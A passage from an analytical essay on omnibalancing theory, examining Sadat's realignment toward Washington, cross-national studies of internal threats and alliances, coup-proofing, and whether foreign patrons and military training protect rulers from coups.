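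Unlike in David's argument, the ruler in Barnett and Levy's account may want help only against a foreign state. Domestic politics matters because it makes the alternative to an alliance more dangerous. An ally's tanks can still protect the ruler at home even if they never leave the frontier, because they make a tax rise unnecessary.

In the war of June 1967, Israel took the Sinai peninsula and Egypt lost about 80% of its weapons. The Soviet Union replaced these free of charge. It sold Egypt others at half price, usually at 2.5% interest over ten to fifteen years, and accepted payment in Egyptian currency. Arms deliveries rose from about $424 million in 1963–66 to $2.2 billion in 1967–73. The alliance limited the extra sacrifice the government had to demand at home but did not eliminate it, since Egypt's own defence spending rose nearly ninefold after the war. Barnett and Levy warn that the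 figures are unreliable, partly because Egypt spread its defence costs over three budgets.

### Sadat's first three years

Nasser died in September 1970, and his successor, Anwar Sadat, had a weak hold on the government. Kassem (2010), in *The Foreign Policy of Anwar Sadat*, describes how Sadat announced a confederation with other Arab republics in his first year, over the protests of his vice-president and his ministers of defence, the interior and presidential affairs. In May 1971 Sadat won the power struggle and had his opponents arrested. The best known of them, the vice-president Ali Sabri, was close to Moscow, yet Sadat signed a fifteen-year friendship treaty with the Soviet Union later that month.

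Over the next year Sadat's position at home got worse. The budget deficit, not counting most defence costs, rose from 194 million Egyptian pounds in 1971 to 315 million in 1972, and people protested in the streets. Moscow had begun to ask for hard currency. In July 1972 Sadat expelled the Soviet military advisers.

Kassem sees this decision as largely an attempt to placate Egyptian officers who resented the advisers. Sadat's national security adviser, Hafez Ismail, told Barnett in 1991 that it was a signal to the Americans. Barnett and Levy argue that economic and political pressure would have forced any Egyptian leader to look abroad for more resources, and that Sadat's personality helps explain why he chose such a dramatic way to do it.

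The expulsion is weaker evidence for David than it looks. A state-centred theory would not expect a country to send away its protector's soldiers while the enemy was dug in across the Suez Canal, but the move was less reckless than it seemed. Soviet personnel whose equipment the Egyptians could not operate stayed on under Egyptian command. The war plan had also shrunk from recapturing all of Sinai to gaining a foothold on the canal's east bank, which did not require large supplies of new Soviet arms. The expulsion also did not end the danger from the army. In November 1972 Egyptian intelligence uncovered a plot by officers to seize Sadat at an engagement party, which the chief of staff blamed on the long stalemate with Israel.

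Egypt was still fighting with Soviet weapons when it attacked in October 1973, so the real change of patron came after the war.

### Could only Washington return Sinai?

Kassem attributes the change to Egypt's main aim since 1967, recovering Sinai, which only the United States, as Israel's principal patron, could secure. Washington was also now more willing to try. The scholar Ofer Israeli argues that after the 1973 war, actively promoting negotiations appeared to serve American interests best and could also increase American influence at Soviet expense. Agreements in 1974 and 1975 moved Israeli forces back from the canal, and in March 1976 Sadat ended the Soviet treaty.

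On this account, Sadat did what any sensible Egyptian leader would have done. Nasser had already moved partway in the same direction. At the Khartoum summit of August 1967, he told other Arab leaders that he doubted they could regain the lost land by force, and he later accepted the United Nations resolution that offered Israel peace in return for territory. Sadat's successor, Hosni Mubarak, also kept the alignment. The Cairo Review's *Shifting Tides* likewise attributes Egypt's change of course to war.

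The bread riots of January 1977 are weak evidence against this argument, because Sadat had already been moving towards Washington for three years. Crowds rioted in several cities after the government cut food subsidies, and Sadat sent the army into Cairo and restored the subsidies. Accounts of his turn to the West sometimes give the riots a large role, but the riots more plausibly explain why he hurried afterwards. He flew to Jerusalem in November 1977 and signed a peace treaty with Israel sixteen months later.

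| Sadat's decision | State-centred expectation | Omnibalancing expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet treaty, May 1971 | Likely, because Israel held Sinai and Moscow supplied the arms | Unclear, because he had just jailed rivals with Soviet ties |
| Expulsion of advisers, July 1972 | Unlikely shortly before a war | Likely, if resentful officers were dangerous |
| War, October 1973 | Likely, as a way to break the deadlock over Sinai | Likely, if the stalemate was turning Egyptians against him |
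| Move to Washington, 1974–76 | Likely, if only Washington could return Sinai | Likely, if he needed money and quiet at home |

The two theories differ over the treaty and the expulsion, and each is right about one of them. They agree about the move to Washington, which is the decision David set out to explain.

Sadat had reason to want Sinai back whether he cared only about Egypt or only about himself. Its loss had deprived the government of canal tolls and oil revenue, and had humiliated an army whose officers had founded the regime. Recovering it would give him more money, a prouder officer corps and less need to keep the country on a war footing.

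Sadat's treatment of the army provides a little more evidence. He overruled one minister of war on limits to Egyptian forces near the canal and on the demilitarisation of much of Sinai, and he pressed on with peace although two foreign ministers resigned. He does not seem to have designed his foreign policy to please his generals. But he appointed a new minister of war six times between 1971 and 1981, which stopped any of them from building a following, and he had three intelligence agencies report to different superiors. He evidently feared the army, and he seems to have dealt with that fear mainly through appointments at home. Soldiers from an Islamist group killed him at a military parade in October 1981, about six months before Israel handed back the last part of Sinai.

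### Why Syria stayed

Syria makes a good comparison because it had much in common with Egypt. Both had lost territory to Israel in 1967, both depended on Soviet arms, and they attacked Israel together in 1973. Hafez al-Assad had taken power in a coup weeks after Sadat became president. Syria had a long record of coups, and Assad came from the Alawite minority. If insecurity at home were enough to make a ruler turn to the United States, Assad should have done so too.

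The wish to recover lost land cannot explain the difference either. Assad wanted the Golan Heights back and regained a strip of them through American mediation in 1974, but he stayed allied with Moscow.

*Switching Sides* (Wallsh 2018) compares Egypt and Syria between 1970 and 2000 and explains their choices by the threats their leaders perceived, their confidence that another ally was available, and how far a realignment would set back their ambitions to change the regional order. The last factor can explain much of Syria's choice. Sadat had largely given up on remaking the region, so he could accept American terms that Assad would not. Confidence in the alternative also matters for omnibalancing, because a frightened ruler who doubts the new patron may well be safer with the old one.

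David could answer that Assad was also protecting himself. Assad was an Alawite whose claim to lead rested on Arab nationalism, so a separate peace with Israel might have been more dangerous to him than losing the Golan. That is plausible, but Sadat's peace was dangerous too. If the theory can explain both why Sadat left Moscow and why Assad stayed, it needs a way to predict which domestic danger a ruler will act on.

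## Do internal threats predict alliances across many countries?

David chose Ethiopia and Egypt to illustrate the theory, so they cannot show how common omnibalancing is. Statistical studies are better suited to this because they also include governments that faced domestic threats but formed no alliance. Two such studies test the theory's central claim across many countries. Both find that governments at risk of rebellion form more alliances of some kind, but neither isolates the risk of a coup, and their results differ on whether foreign threats matter.

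### Different treaties for different threats

Edry, Johnson and Leeds (2021), in *Threats at Home and Abroad*, studied 180 countries between 1946 and 2009. Their data contain 8,665 observations, each covering one country in one year. Earlier researchers had struggled to find a consistent link between foreign threats and new alliances. Edry and colleagues argued that this work had neglected threats from inside a country.

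They separated treaties into three kinds. Members of a *defence pact* promise to fight for a partner that is attacked. Members of a *consultation pact* promise only to confer in a crisis. Members of a *neutrality or nonaggression pact* promise to stay out of a partner's wars or not to attack each other.

A government that fears rebels may have little use for a defence pact, which normally applies to attacks by other states. A consultation pact gives it a foreign partner to call on, and the rebels may expect that partner to send the government arms or money. A nonaggression pact could help if it led a neighbour to stop sheltering the rebels. David described this kind of concession to a lesser enemy.

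Edry and colleagues measured foreign threat by adding up the power of each country's likely adversaries. These were neighbours that were not allies and had different foreign policy preferences, plus major powers aligned with the other side. The measure is close to Walt's idea of threat because it combines power with proximity and, very roughly, intentions.

The measure of internal threat was politically excluded ethnic groups, meaning those whose members have no share of power in the national government. Such groups have more reason to rebel than groups in government, and researchers can observe the exclusion before any fighting starts. A count of actual rebellions would miss the ones that an alliance had prevented, so a ruler whose treaty deterred rebels would look as if he had never been in danger.

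When foreign threat was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance of a case from the average), a country was 59% more likely to form a defence pact. Countries with a small excluded group were 54% more likely to form a consultation pact, and those with a large one were 68% more likely. Excluded groups had no clear effect on defence pacts.

These percentages are increases on a low base, since most countries form no alliance in most years. For example, if a country had a 2% chance of signing a consultation pact in a given year, a small excluded group would raise it to about 3.1% and a large one to about 3.4%. The two figures are close, so having an excluded group at all seems to matter more than its size.

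On this evidence, alliances respond to both domestic danger, as David argued, and foreign danger, as Walt did. The two dangers seem to produce different treaties. Earlier studies may have had trouble because they counted all alliances together, mixing governments that wanted soldiers to defend the border with governments that wanted help against rebels.

Edry and colleagues also linked domestic instability to neutrality pacts, and they considered excluded groups with many ethnic kin in another country. Such groups, like the Somalis of the Ogaden, can push a government to seek cooperation abroad because they threaten its borders as well as its stability. But these threats are harder to classify as internal or external, since a government worried about a group with kin next door is usually worried about the neighbour too.

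An ethnic rebellion, such as the one in Eritrea, can also threaten the country as much as it threatens the ruler, so these results don't show that rulers put their own survival ahead of the country's.

### Revolutions bring allies, riots do not

In *Who Protects Me from Whom?*, Nakamura (2011) set out to test omnibalancing itself by studying leaders of developing states from 1945 to 2001. Nakamura examined whether a leader's country formed a defence pact or an *entente*, an agreement to consult or cooperate in a crisis. Nakamura left out treaties that promised only neutrality or nonaggression, reasoning that such treaties are of little use to leaders who want weapons.

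Nakamura combined domestic threats into two indexes. The revolutionary index covers revolutions, civil wars, guerrilla activity and changes of regime type. The political index covers demonstrations, riots, general strikes, assassination attempts and coups. Nakamura based the measure of foreign threat on the strategic rivals that the political scientist William Thompson had identified for each country.

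Revolutionary threats were associated with more alliances, as Nakamura expected. In the model that includes all three kinds of threat, each extra point on the revolutionary index multiplies the odds of forming an alliance by about 1.24 (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.46). But political threats were associated with fewer alliances, which contradicts the hypothesis. Each extra point on that index multiplies the odds by about 0.68 (interval 0.49 to 0.93).

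Nakamura's explanation, which draws on Ayoob, is that leaders deliberately let tension build until civil war looks likely, because foreign powers will then send more weapons. Some rulers may have done this, but it would be dangerous for one facing a coup, and the data do not distinguish it from simpler explanations. For example, foreign governments may avoid signing treaties with a leader who could be out of power in a month, or the leader may be too busy with a general strike to negotiate one.

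The negative result counts against omnibalancing more than Nakamura allows. Demonstrations and strikes are milder than civil war, but the political index also includes coups, which are central to David's theory. Nakamura's own hypotheses listed coups among the revolutionary threats, so the index does not match the argument it was meant to test. In Nakamura's main survival model, an extra point on the political index raises the rate at which leaders lose office by 24%, compared with 18% for an extra point on the revolutionary index. The two scales may not be comparable, but a ruler seeking protection against every threat to his hold on power should have looked for allies against both kinds.

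The index may hide the effect of coup threats by combining coups with riots and strikes. If riots and strikes are much more common than coups, they could produce the negative result even if fear of a coup makes rulers look for allies. We cannot tell without measuring coups separately.

Nakamura found that foreign threats had no clear effect on alliance formation, but this is too little evidence to conclude, as Nakamura did, that omnibalancing holds and balance of power theory does not. The standard error on foreign threat is larger than the estimate, so the data are compatible with foreign rivals making alliances more likely, making them less likely, or having no effect on them. Nakamura also hypothesized only that leaders do "not necessarily" form alliances against foreign threats, which hardly any result could refute.

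The disagreement with Edry and colleagues may come largely from how the treaties were grouped. Nakamura combined defence pacts and ententes, which could have diluted an effect of foreign threat on defence pacts, and the effect of revolutionary threats could have come entirely from ententes. If so, the two studies would agree. They also cover different countries, as Nakamura's sample excludes the rich states that joined some of the best-known defence pacts against foreign enemies.

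### Do leaders with allies last longer?

Nakamura also tested whether leaders with allies stay in office longer, using data on 932 leaders, 817 of whom lost office during the period. The test uses a Cox model, which compares the rates at which leaders lose office after the same time in power. A *hazard ratio* of 0.80 means that leaders with an ally lose office at 80% of the rate of otherwise similar leaders without one, and a ratio above 1 means they lose it faster. The figures below are converted from Nakamura's coefficients, with intervals calculated from the standard errors.

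| Type of alliance or ally | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Defence pact | 0.80 | 0.66–0.98 |
| Entente | 0.81 | 0.65–1.01 |
| China | 0.36 | 0.19–0.69 |
| Soviet Union or Russia | 0.65 | 0.45–0.94 |
| United Kingdom | 0.97 | 0.74–1.26 |
| France | 1.28 | 0.95–1.71 |
| United States | 1.38 | 1.13–1.68 |

When Nakamura tests the two kinds of treaty separately, leaders with a defence pact last somewhat longer, and the estimate for ententes is almost the same. In models for 1972 to 2001 that include both, the ratio for defence pacts is 0.78, while the ratio for ententes moves to 0.91, with a wide margin of error. So the treaties that Edry and colleagues link to internal threats may not be the ones associated with longer rule.

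The differences between patrons are much larger. Nakamura attributes them partly to regime type. China and the Soviet Union mostly allied with autocracies, while the United States and France tended to ally with democracies, and democratic leaders in the sample lost office at about three times the rate of autocrats. The models control for regime type, but only in four broad categories.

Losing office is also much too broad a measure for this purpose. Nakamura counts any year in which a leader leaves power, so a president who steps down at the end of a fixed term counts the same as one whom soldiers overthrow. Many American allies in this period were Latin American republics with presidential terms. The American ratio of 1.38 is therefore poor evidence that an alliance with the United States exposed leaders to coups.

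The Chinese ratio of 0.36 has a different weakness, since China has had very few formal allies. One of them, North Korea, had only two leaders between 1948 and 2001. The ratio may therefore reflect the unusual politics of a few governments more than anything China did for them.

Nakamura records whether an alliance existed but not who signed it, so a ruler may have inherited the treaty from a predecessor or even from the government he overthrew. A patron may also prefer to sign with rulers who already look durable, which would produce a hazard ratio below 1 even if the alliance had no effect.

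The evidence on aid is less clear. American military aid was associated with a lower rate of losing office, but the estimate is only about one and a half times its standard error, too imprecise to rule out no effect. American economic aid had no detectable effect. Foreign threats were associated with longer tenures, perhaps because they rally people behind the government. This is consistent with David's premise that foreign enemies are often less dangerous to rulers than domestic ones, although secure rulers may also be more willing to keep up a rivalry.

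### Problems with the significance tests

In the notes, Nakamura describes the tests of alliance formation as two-tailed, meaning they can detect an effect in either direction. By the usual standard, an estimate in such a test must be at least about 1.96 times its standard error to be significant at the 5% level. When Nakamura tests each index on its own, the ratio is 1.84 for revolutionary threats and 1.91 for political threats, but Nakamura marks both as significant at that level in the table.

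In the model that includes all the threats together, the result for revolutionary threats is significant at the 1% level in a two-tailed test. The result for political threats is significant only at the 5% level, but the table marks it at 1%. The table's marks are consistent with one-tailed tests, which have lower thresholds because they count evidence in only one direction. Researchers should choose that direction in advance, and the result for political threats was the opposite of what was predicted.

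The survival table is labelled as using one-tailed tests, but some of its significance marks are too generous even by that standard. Defence pacts and alliances with Russia are each marked as significant at the 1% level but reach only the 5% level. One estimate for American military aid is marked as significant even though it is about a seventh of its standard error, probably because of a misplaced decimal point.

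None of this overturns the main finding on revolutionary threats, but that finding is fragile. It is clear only when the model also includes the political index, which has the opposite effect.

### The missing coup

A test of omnibalancing should include coups because they are a major threat to rulers in these countries. *Regime vulnerability and the diversionary threat of force* (Powell 2014) cites Milan Svolik's finding that coups removed 205 of the 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means, or about 68%. An excluded ethnic group is a reasonable sign of civil war risk but a poor sign of coup risk, because the people best placed to stage a coup already have positions in the army or the government. A ruler may even exclude a group because he fears its officers, so exclusion could be highest where he has already reduced the risk of a coup.

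The risks of a coup and of civil war can move in opposite directions. *Coup-proofing* means organising the security forces so that they cannot easily overthrow the ruler, for example by setting up a presidential guard to counterbalance the army. Using data on African states, *Trading coups for civil war* (Powell 2014) found that having more of these counterweights significantly raised a country's risk of civil conflict. Powell argues that leaders who fear a coup weaken their own armies and accept a greater risk of rebellion in exchange. Combining the two risks into a single index of "internal threat" would hide this trade-off.

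Coup-proofing also doesn't show how worried a ruler is. In *Coup risk, coup-proofing strategy and leader survival*, Sudduth (2017) estimated coup risk from several indicators of the army's willingness and ability to act, and found that leaders did less coup-proofing when the risk was higher. This is probably because a strong army can threaten a coup if the ruler tries to weaken it. So a ruler may leave the army alone out of fear, and one with several rival guards may be fairly safe.

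Foreign threats can also depend on coup risk. Powell's study of diversionary conflict found that regimes more vulnerable to a coup start more international disputes, although this tendency is weaker where coup-proofing is stronger. If a ruler starts a dispute with a neighbour to keep his generals occupied and then seeks an ally against that neighbour, a statistical model may attribute the alliance to the foreign threat, even though the original cause was the threat from his generals.

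### Do coup-proofed regimes find allies?

Two studies of how coup-proofing affects alliances seem to conflict. Coup-proofing measures such as promoting officers for loyalty and keeping the branches of the armed forces apart make an army fight badly. In *Recouping after Coup-Proofing*, Brown, Fariss and McMahon (2016) argued that rulers threatened by a foreign enemy compensate by forming alliances or seeking chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They found support for both predictions in worldwide data from 1970 to 2001.

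This mechanism differs from David's. The ruler fears the army, weakens it, and then needs an ally because the army can no longer defend the country. The alliance protects him from his neighbours directly, but from his officers only by making it safer to keep the army weak. Barnett and Levy described something similar in Egypt, where Soviet arms made it easier to avoid politically dangerous sacrifices at home.

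The causation may also run the other way. Brown and colleagues mention an earlier argument by Hillel Frisch that a great-power patron makes it feasible for a regime to divide its forces. Both could be true, since a ruler might take a patron, split the army and then depend on the patron more than before.

McWard and Yoon (2024), in *Preventing Coups and Seeking Allies*, found that coup-proofing makes a nondemocratic regime less likely to form an alliance when the potential ally faces a high foreign threat. A threatened government wants a partner that can fight, and a coup-proofed army offers little help. McWard and Yoon found that this military weakness explained the effect, rather than fear that the coup-proofed regime would be attacked and need rescuing.

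The two findings are consistent if coup-proofed regimes want allies more but some potential allies are less willing to join them. A distant superpower that mainly wants bases or United Nations votes can overlook a weak army, but a frightened neighbour cannot. This would also help explain Nakamura's negative result on political threats. Insecure rulers may well have sought protection and been turned down, since treaty records include only agreements that both sides accepted.

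The policy concessions allies make to each other also depend on who needs the alliance more. McWard and Yoon found that a coup-proofing regime offers its ally more concessions when the regime faces greater foreign threat. When the ally faces greater threat, it may concede less to the coup-proofing regime, perhaps because it expects little military help in return.

### Alignments without a treaty

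Studies that count alliances leave out much of what a threatened ruler might want. Sadat's realignment toward Washington, which David set out to explain, produced no mutual defence treaty, so an alliance count could miss it. Rulers can also get loans, bodyguards and warnings of plots without an alliance. Even formal alliances often involve little daily contact. According to *Five Questions on Defense Cooperation Agreements* (Kinne 2025), only 10–15% require any peacetime activity.

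Defence cooperation agreements fill part of the gap. These treaties between two countries set rules for routine military work such as training, joint exercises, arms purchases and sharing secret information, but don't commit either country to defend the other. Kinne (2018), in *Defense Cooperation Agreements and the Emergence of a Global Security Network*, reports that nearly a thousand were in force, while new alliances had become quite rare. Kinne (2020), in *The Defense Cooperation Agreement Dataset*, reports that by 2010 these agreements linked almost as many pairs of countries as alliances did, and that most pairs with an agreement had no formal alliance.

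Most such agreements are symmetrical on paper, and countries as secure as France and Estonia sign them, so signing one does not by itself show that a ruler is seeking a patron. Kinne's 2018 study also found that the agreements spread largely through networks. Governments are more likely to sign with a country that already has many partners, or with one that shares a partner with them, because existing agreements reveal who can be trusted and what terms they accept. To support omnibalancing, a test would have to show that insecurity at home helps explain who signs even after accounting for these network effects.

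*Institutionalized Defense Cooperation and Regime Security* (Rahman 2026) examines coup attempts in 160 countries from 1980 to 2010. The odds of a coup attempt were less than half as high in countries with at least one defence cooperation agreement as in countries with none, and the pattern also held among developing countries alone. The odds were lower still in countries with more agreements, but the extra benefit was no longer detectable beyond about eight to ten. Formal defence alliances showed no consistent benefit, and in some models they were associated with more coup attempts.

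Safer governments might simply sign more agreements, and Rahman tried to rule this out in two ways. The first used the spread of agreements among neighbouring countries to predict which governments would sign, since a country's own coup risk is unlikely to cause its neighbours to sign treaties. The second tracked countries before and after they signed their first agreement and compared them with countries that had not yet signed or never did. Both supported the original result. The first is less convincing because a calmer region could both encourage agreements and discourage coups.

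Rahman studies the effects of the agreements and doesn't test whether rulers sign them out of fear. If the findings are right, they complicate any such test. Rulers who signed because they feared a coup would afterwards look safer than rulers who did not sign, so comparing current coup risk could make it seem that the signers had little to fear. A researcher would need to measure the risk before each agreement.

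Insecure rulers may also protect one another. Cottiero (2020) finds that African leaders at greater risk of removal contributed more to security missions in neighbouring countries between 1990 and 2015, and interprets this as mutual insurance, in which a president who sends troops to save a neighbour can hope for troops, or at least asylum, later. The finding supports the idea that domestic fear shapes cooperation abroad, but it concerns partnerships between vulnerable governments, while David's theory was mainly about powerful patrons.

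### Which patron did the ruler turn down?

Omnibalancing is a theory about how rulers choose between patrons. Edry and colleagues, like Nakamura, tested whether a government formed an alliance in a given year, but did not compare the partner it chose with the others it could have had. If a ruler faced a rebellion and then allied with the power best able to defend the border, the case would count as evidence of a link between internal threats and alliances, even though omnibalancing predicts he would reject that partner.

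McWard and Yoon compare potential allies by the foreign threats those allies face, but a direct test would require knowing which of the available powers were willing to train a guard, lend money for the army's pay or send troops during a coup. Such offers are often secret, and those a ruler declined are especially hard to find.

Counting alliances could badly misrepresent the choice facing the ruler in the opening example. If he signed the defence treaty, both studies would record a new alliance. If he accepted the palace guard, the loan and the warnings of plots without a formal treaty, they would record nothing, even though omnibalancing predicts this choice.

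## Does a foreign patron keep a ruler in power?

Omnibalancing could be right about how rulers choose patrons even if patrons did not help them stay in power. But rulers can see what happens to other rulers, and they would have little reason to keep seeking protection if those with patrons fell as often as those without. Nakamura finds that leaders with defence pacts lose office somewhat more slowly, but this does not settle whether patrons keep rulers in power, because the finding concerns treaties and counts every way of leaving office.

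Whether a foreign patron can keep a ruler in power depends largely on who is trying to remove the ruler. Coup plotters are insiders, usually officers with posts close to the centre of power, who need few accomplices and may finish within a day. Rebels and protesters are outsiders who have to gather strength first, so the ruler usually sees them coming. Foreign help against one of these threats can be useless against the other, or can make it worse.

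### What a patron can provide

A patron's money mainly helps a ruler against insiders. The ruler can use it to pay officers on time and to keep party bosses or clan leaders loyal. It also helps against rebels, since unpaid soldiers tend not to fight. But plotters may expect the same patron to pay them once they have taken power.

Foreign arms are more useful against rebels and neighbours than against coup plotters. In *When human capital threatens the Capitol*, Savage and Caverley (2017) point out that plotters rarely use many aircraft or armoured vehicles, because a coup depends on quickly seizing places like the palace and the radio station. Free weapons can still protect a ruler from the army indirectly, if the ruler spends the money saved on a second force to watch the army.

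Foreign bodyguards and troops can help a ruler against both coups and rebellions, but rebellions can require far more of them. A few hundred soldiers may be enough to defeat a coup, because the plotters usually have a small force and are counting on the rest of the army to stand aside. French paratroopers restored President Léon M'ba of Gabon in February 1964, within two days of his overthrow. Holding a large country against rebels can take many thousands of soldiers. In either case the soldiers obey their own government, so the ruler's safety depends on that government's decision, which may come too late.

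Intelligence is especially valuable against coups because they depend on secrecy. A patron with contacts in the officer corps may learn of plots that the ruler's own police miss. In 2014 the United States learned of a plot against Yahya Jammeh, the ruler of the Gambia, and according to Savage and Caverley it took steps that allowed Senegal to intercept the plotters on their way. The United States had little reason to like Jammeh, who was a repressive ruler, so even a government that gives a ruler little support may warn him of a plot. But a patron can also use its contacts to encourage a coup.

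Denying rebels a refuge abroad works only against opponents outside the regime. In the 1975 Algiers Agreement, Iraq gave the shah of Iran the river border he wanted, and he stopped supporting the Kurdish rebels in Iraq. Their revolt collapsed within weeks. A patron with enough influence over a hostile neighbour could spare its client such a concession.

Training is harder to classify, because soldiers who are better at fighting rebels may also be better at overthrowing the government. Most of the best-known evidence on whether patrons protect rulers concerns this problem.

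### Soviet and American clients

In *The Durability of Client Regimes* (2020), Casey assembled data on every autocratic client regime from 1946 to 2010 and found that Soviet support reduced the risk of collapse, while support from the United States, France or Britain had no association with survival. In a Democracy Paradox interview about his later book, *Adam Casey on How Military Aid Can Stabilize and Destabilize Foreign Autocrats* (2024), he says that client dictatorships as a group lasted slightly longer than others, but that the Soviet clients account for the whole difference. Western-backed dictatorships lasted about as long as those with no patron, despite billions in aid. Some, like the Saudi monarchy, have been very durable, but he considers Guatemala's series of military governments more typical.

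The gap comes from coups. In these data, the armed forces overthrew American-backed regimes many times but never a Soviet-backed one. Casey attributes this to how each patron organised its clients' armies.

The Soviet Union helped its clients put their armies under the ruling party's control, as it had done at home. Party representatives served inside military units, superiors screened officers for political loyalty, and a separate security service ran informers among them. An officer who wanted to plan a coup had to find accomplices without approaching anyone who would report him. The United States also modelled its clients' armies on its own, as professional forces independent of any party. In a fragile dictatorship, such an army may be the strongest organisation in the country and have few ties to the ruler.

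South Vietnam shows how a foreign patron could fail to protect a ruler. Its president, Ngo Dinh Diem, gave top commands to political allies and set up a paramilitary force and several overlapping intelligence agencies. His American advisers thought this irrational because it weakened an army that was supposed to fight communists. But in November 1960 American-trained paratroopers nearly overthrew him. Diem telephoned the American embassy during the coup attempt but did not get the clear support he expected. His paramilitary guard held out until loyal troops arrived. Three years later the United States supported the coup that removed him.

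Soviet methods were less successful at producing armies that could win wars. Casey says in the Democracy Paradox interview that Moscow had trouble building effective forces in Afghanistan and Ethiopia. Mengistu's career fits this pattern, as he survived a coup attempt in 1989 and then lost Ethiopia to rebels.

These results cover regimes, however, rather than the individual rulers David's theory is about. In December 1979 Soviet troops killed the Afghan leader, Hafizullah Amin, and Moscow installed Babrak Karmal. In 1986 it replaced Karmal with Mohammad Najibullah. The same party governed throughout, so a study of regimes would record no collapse. A patron with agents throughout the army and police can protect a ruler from his officers, but it can also replace him, so he might reasonably prefer to face the officers without its protection.

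The finding that no Soviet client fell to its army also depends on how a client is defined. Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana had Soviet weapons and Soviet advisers for his presidential guard when his army overthrew him in 1966, so his government presumably does not count as a client. That is defensible, since he had not let Moscow reorganise the whole army, but the finding then applies to rulers who accepted deep Soviet involvement and probably not to everyone who bought Soviet guns.

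A ruler can also copy the Soviet system without a Soviet patron. In *Considering the Lessons of the Cold War*, a Literary Hub extract from his book, Casey describes how Iran's revolutionary government attached clerics to army units to monitor their loyalty and built the Revolutionary Guards as a separate force with its own informers. He adds that China, which still has a party army, has mostly given its partners weapons and has not tried to reorganise their armed forces, though it does train foreign police.

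### Who gets a patron?

Comparing rulers who have patrons with rulers who don't can be misleading, because the most endangered rulers have the most reason to seek a patron. Suppose endangered rulers have a 40% chance of falling within five years, safe rulers have a 10% chance, and a patron cuts either risk by a quarter. If 80% of clients are endangered but only 20% of other rulers are, 25.5% of clients will fall, compared with 16% of the others. Patrons would appear to be doing harm even though they had reduced every client's risk.

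This may partly explain why Western support looks useless in Casey's data. A ruler who turned to Washington because his army was restless may have needed American help just to last as long as the average ruler.

But patrons also choose their clients, and they may avoid rulers who look likely to fall. Suppose endangered rulers fall 40% of the time and other rulers 10%. If 20% of a patron's clients are endangered, compared with 80% of rulers who aren't its clients, then 16% of its clients will fall, against 34% of the other rulers, even if the patron does nothing to help. This kind of selection could have made Soviet protection look more effective than it was. Moscow held back from Ethiopia until Mengistu had defeated his rivals, and several of its other partners, including the communist parties of China and Vietnam, had already built loyal armies while fighting their way to power.

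If Casey's explanation is right, Soviet clients should have been unusually safe from coups in particular. They were, and this is better evidence than long survival alone. Evidence that the same regimes became safer after Soviet advisers arrived would be stronger still, because a party that won a civil war with its own army would be hard to overthrow from within whoever its patron was.

### Does American training cause coups?

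Savage and Caverley tested one part of the American approach using data on 189 countries from 1970 to 2009. They concentrated on International Military Education and Training, a programme that pays for foreign officers to take American courses. The courses include human rights and civilian control of the military, so this programme should be the American training most likely to discourage coups.

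*Training the Man on Horseback* (War on the Rocks, 2017), the researchers' summary of their own study, reports that countries that received no foreign military training in a given year had a 2.7% chance of a military-backed coup attempt the next year, compared with 5.3% for countries that received some. Training still roughly doubled the risk after adjustment for national wealth, recent coups, civil war and other differences. Savage's *Europe is training military forces in weak states* puts the increase for the average country at from about 1% to 2% a year. If those risks stayed constant for a decade, the chance of at least one attempt would rise from about 10% to 18%.

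Their explanation is that a ruler can't take training away from the officers who receive it. When a patron sends money or equipment, the ruler can often shift other funds towards a guard force that counterbalances the army or towards paying supporters, but trained officers keep their skills and prestige. Captain Amadou Sanogo, who led Mali's coup of March 2012, had trained in the United States and wore a US Marine Corps pin. He was also a popular English teacher on his base, which helped him take charge of the mutinying soldiers there.

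Two other results support this explanation. American military aid other than training had no clear effect on coups, and training had no detectable link with coup attempts that the military did not back. If the United States were simply training officers in unstable countries, one would expect attempts without military backing to be more common there too. Such attempts are rare, however, so the analysis could miss a modest effect.

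The paper also argues that selection should work against its finding. A recent coup is the best predictor of another, and the United States tends to cut training after one, so the countries it trains should be safer to begin with. That answers the most obvious objection, but American officials could still be giving more training to countries where they expect trouble for reasons the data don't capture.

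Going by the raw figures, training seems to make officers more likely to attempt a coup, but there is less evidence that it makes them better at carrying one out. Countries with training account for 60% of the attempts and almost two-thirds of the successes, so their plotters succeeded only a little more often than others did.

This seems to conflict with *Institutionalized Defense Cooperation and Regime Security*, which linked defence cooperation agreements, many of which include training, to fewer coup attempts. Both studies start from the idea that a ruler cannot easily divert this kind of help away from the army. Savage and Caverley infer that it makes officers stronger, while Rahman infers that it gives them something to lose, because a coup might end the joint exercises, weapons deliveries and places on foreign courses.

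Which effect is larger probably depends on what officers expect the foreign partner to do after a coup. The partner can cut off a ten-year supply of spare parts, but it can't take back training an officer has already completed. Casey argues in the Literary Hub extract that after the Cold War the United States was free to punish coups where it had no strategic reason to overlook them, and that its training had not improved at teaching respect for civilian rule. If so, renewed competition between great powers could make officers more willing to attempt coups, since a patron that fears losing a country to a rival may overlook how its new rulers took power.

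The kind of training may also matter. Scharpf and Savage (2025), in *Foreign Training, Course Content, and Political Militarization*, criticise earlier work for paying little attention to what soldiers are taught, and they separate courses by type. Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes (2026), in *African Coups and the Elite-Forces Trap*, think the elite units in American counterterrorism programmes are raising the risk of coups across West Africa. They point to Benin, which had kept civilian control of its army until soldiers attempted a coup in December 2025. Nigerian jets and troops helped defeat the attempt, so foreign assistance may have both contributed to the coup risk and helped the government survive.

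### Less reason to compromise

A ruler who expects a patron to pay for repression has less reason to share power. Boutton (2021), in *Military Aid, Regime Vulnerability and the Escalation of Political Violence*, argues that this explains why American military aid fails in some countries. An insecure leader tries to consolidate power by pushing rivals out of the government, and some of them respond with violence. Fear of that violence might hold back a leader without aid, but one who receives aid goes further, expecting the patron to help deal with the consequences. Economists call this *moral hazard*: people take more risks when someone else will bear part of any loss.

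Boutton measures each regime's vulnerability indirectly and argues that the effect of aid depends on it. This is a difficulty for omnibalancing because the rulers with the strongest motive to seek a patron are also the most likely to use its help in ways that create new enemies. They may still be acting sensibly, since a ruler may knowingly accept more rebellion in return for fewer coups, as Powell argued of African leaders.

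A visible patron can also provoke nationalists. In 1964 Iran's parliament gave American military personnel immunity from prosecution in Iranian courts. Khomeini denounced the law as a surrender of the country's independence, and the shah exiled him. He returned in 1979 to lead the revolution. Many other grievances contributed to the shah's fall, but this one came directly from the alliance that was meant to protect him. Quiet help, such as warnings of plots, should carry less of this risk than bases and uniformed advisers.

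### Assad and the absent patrons

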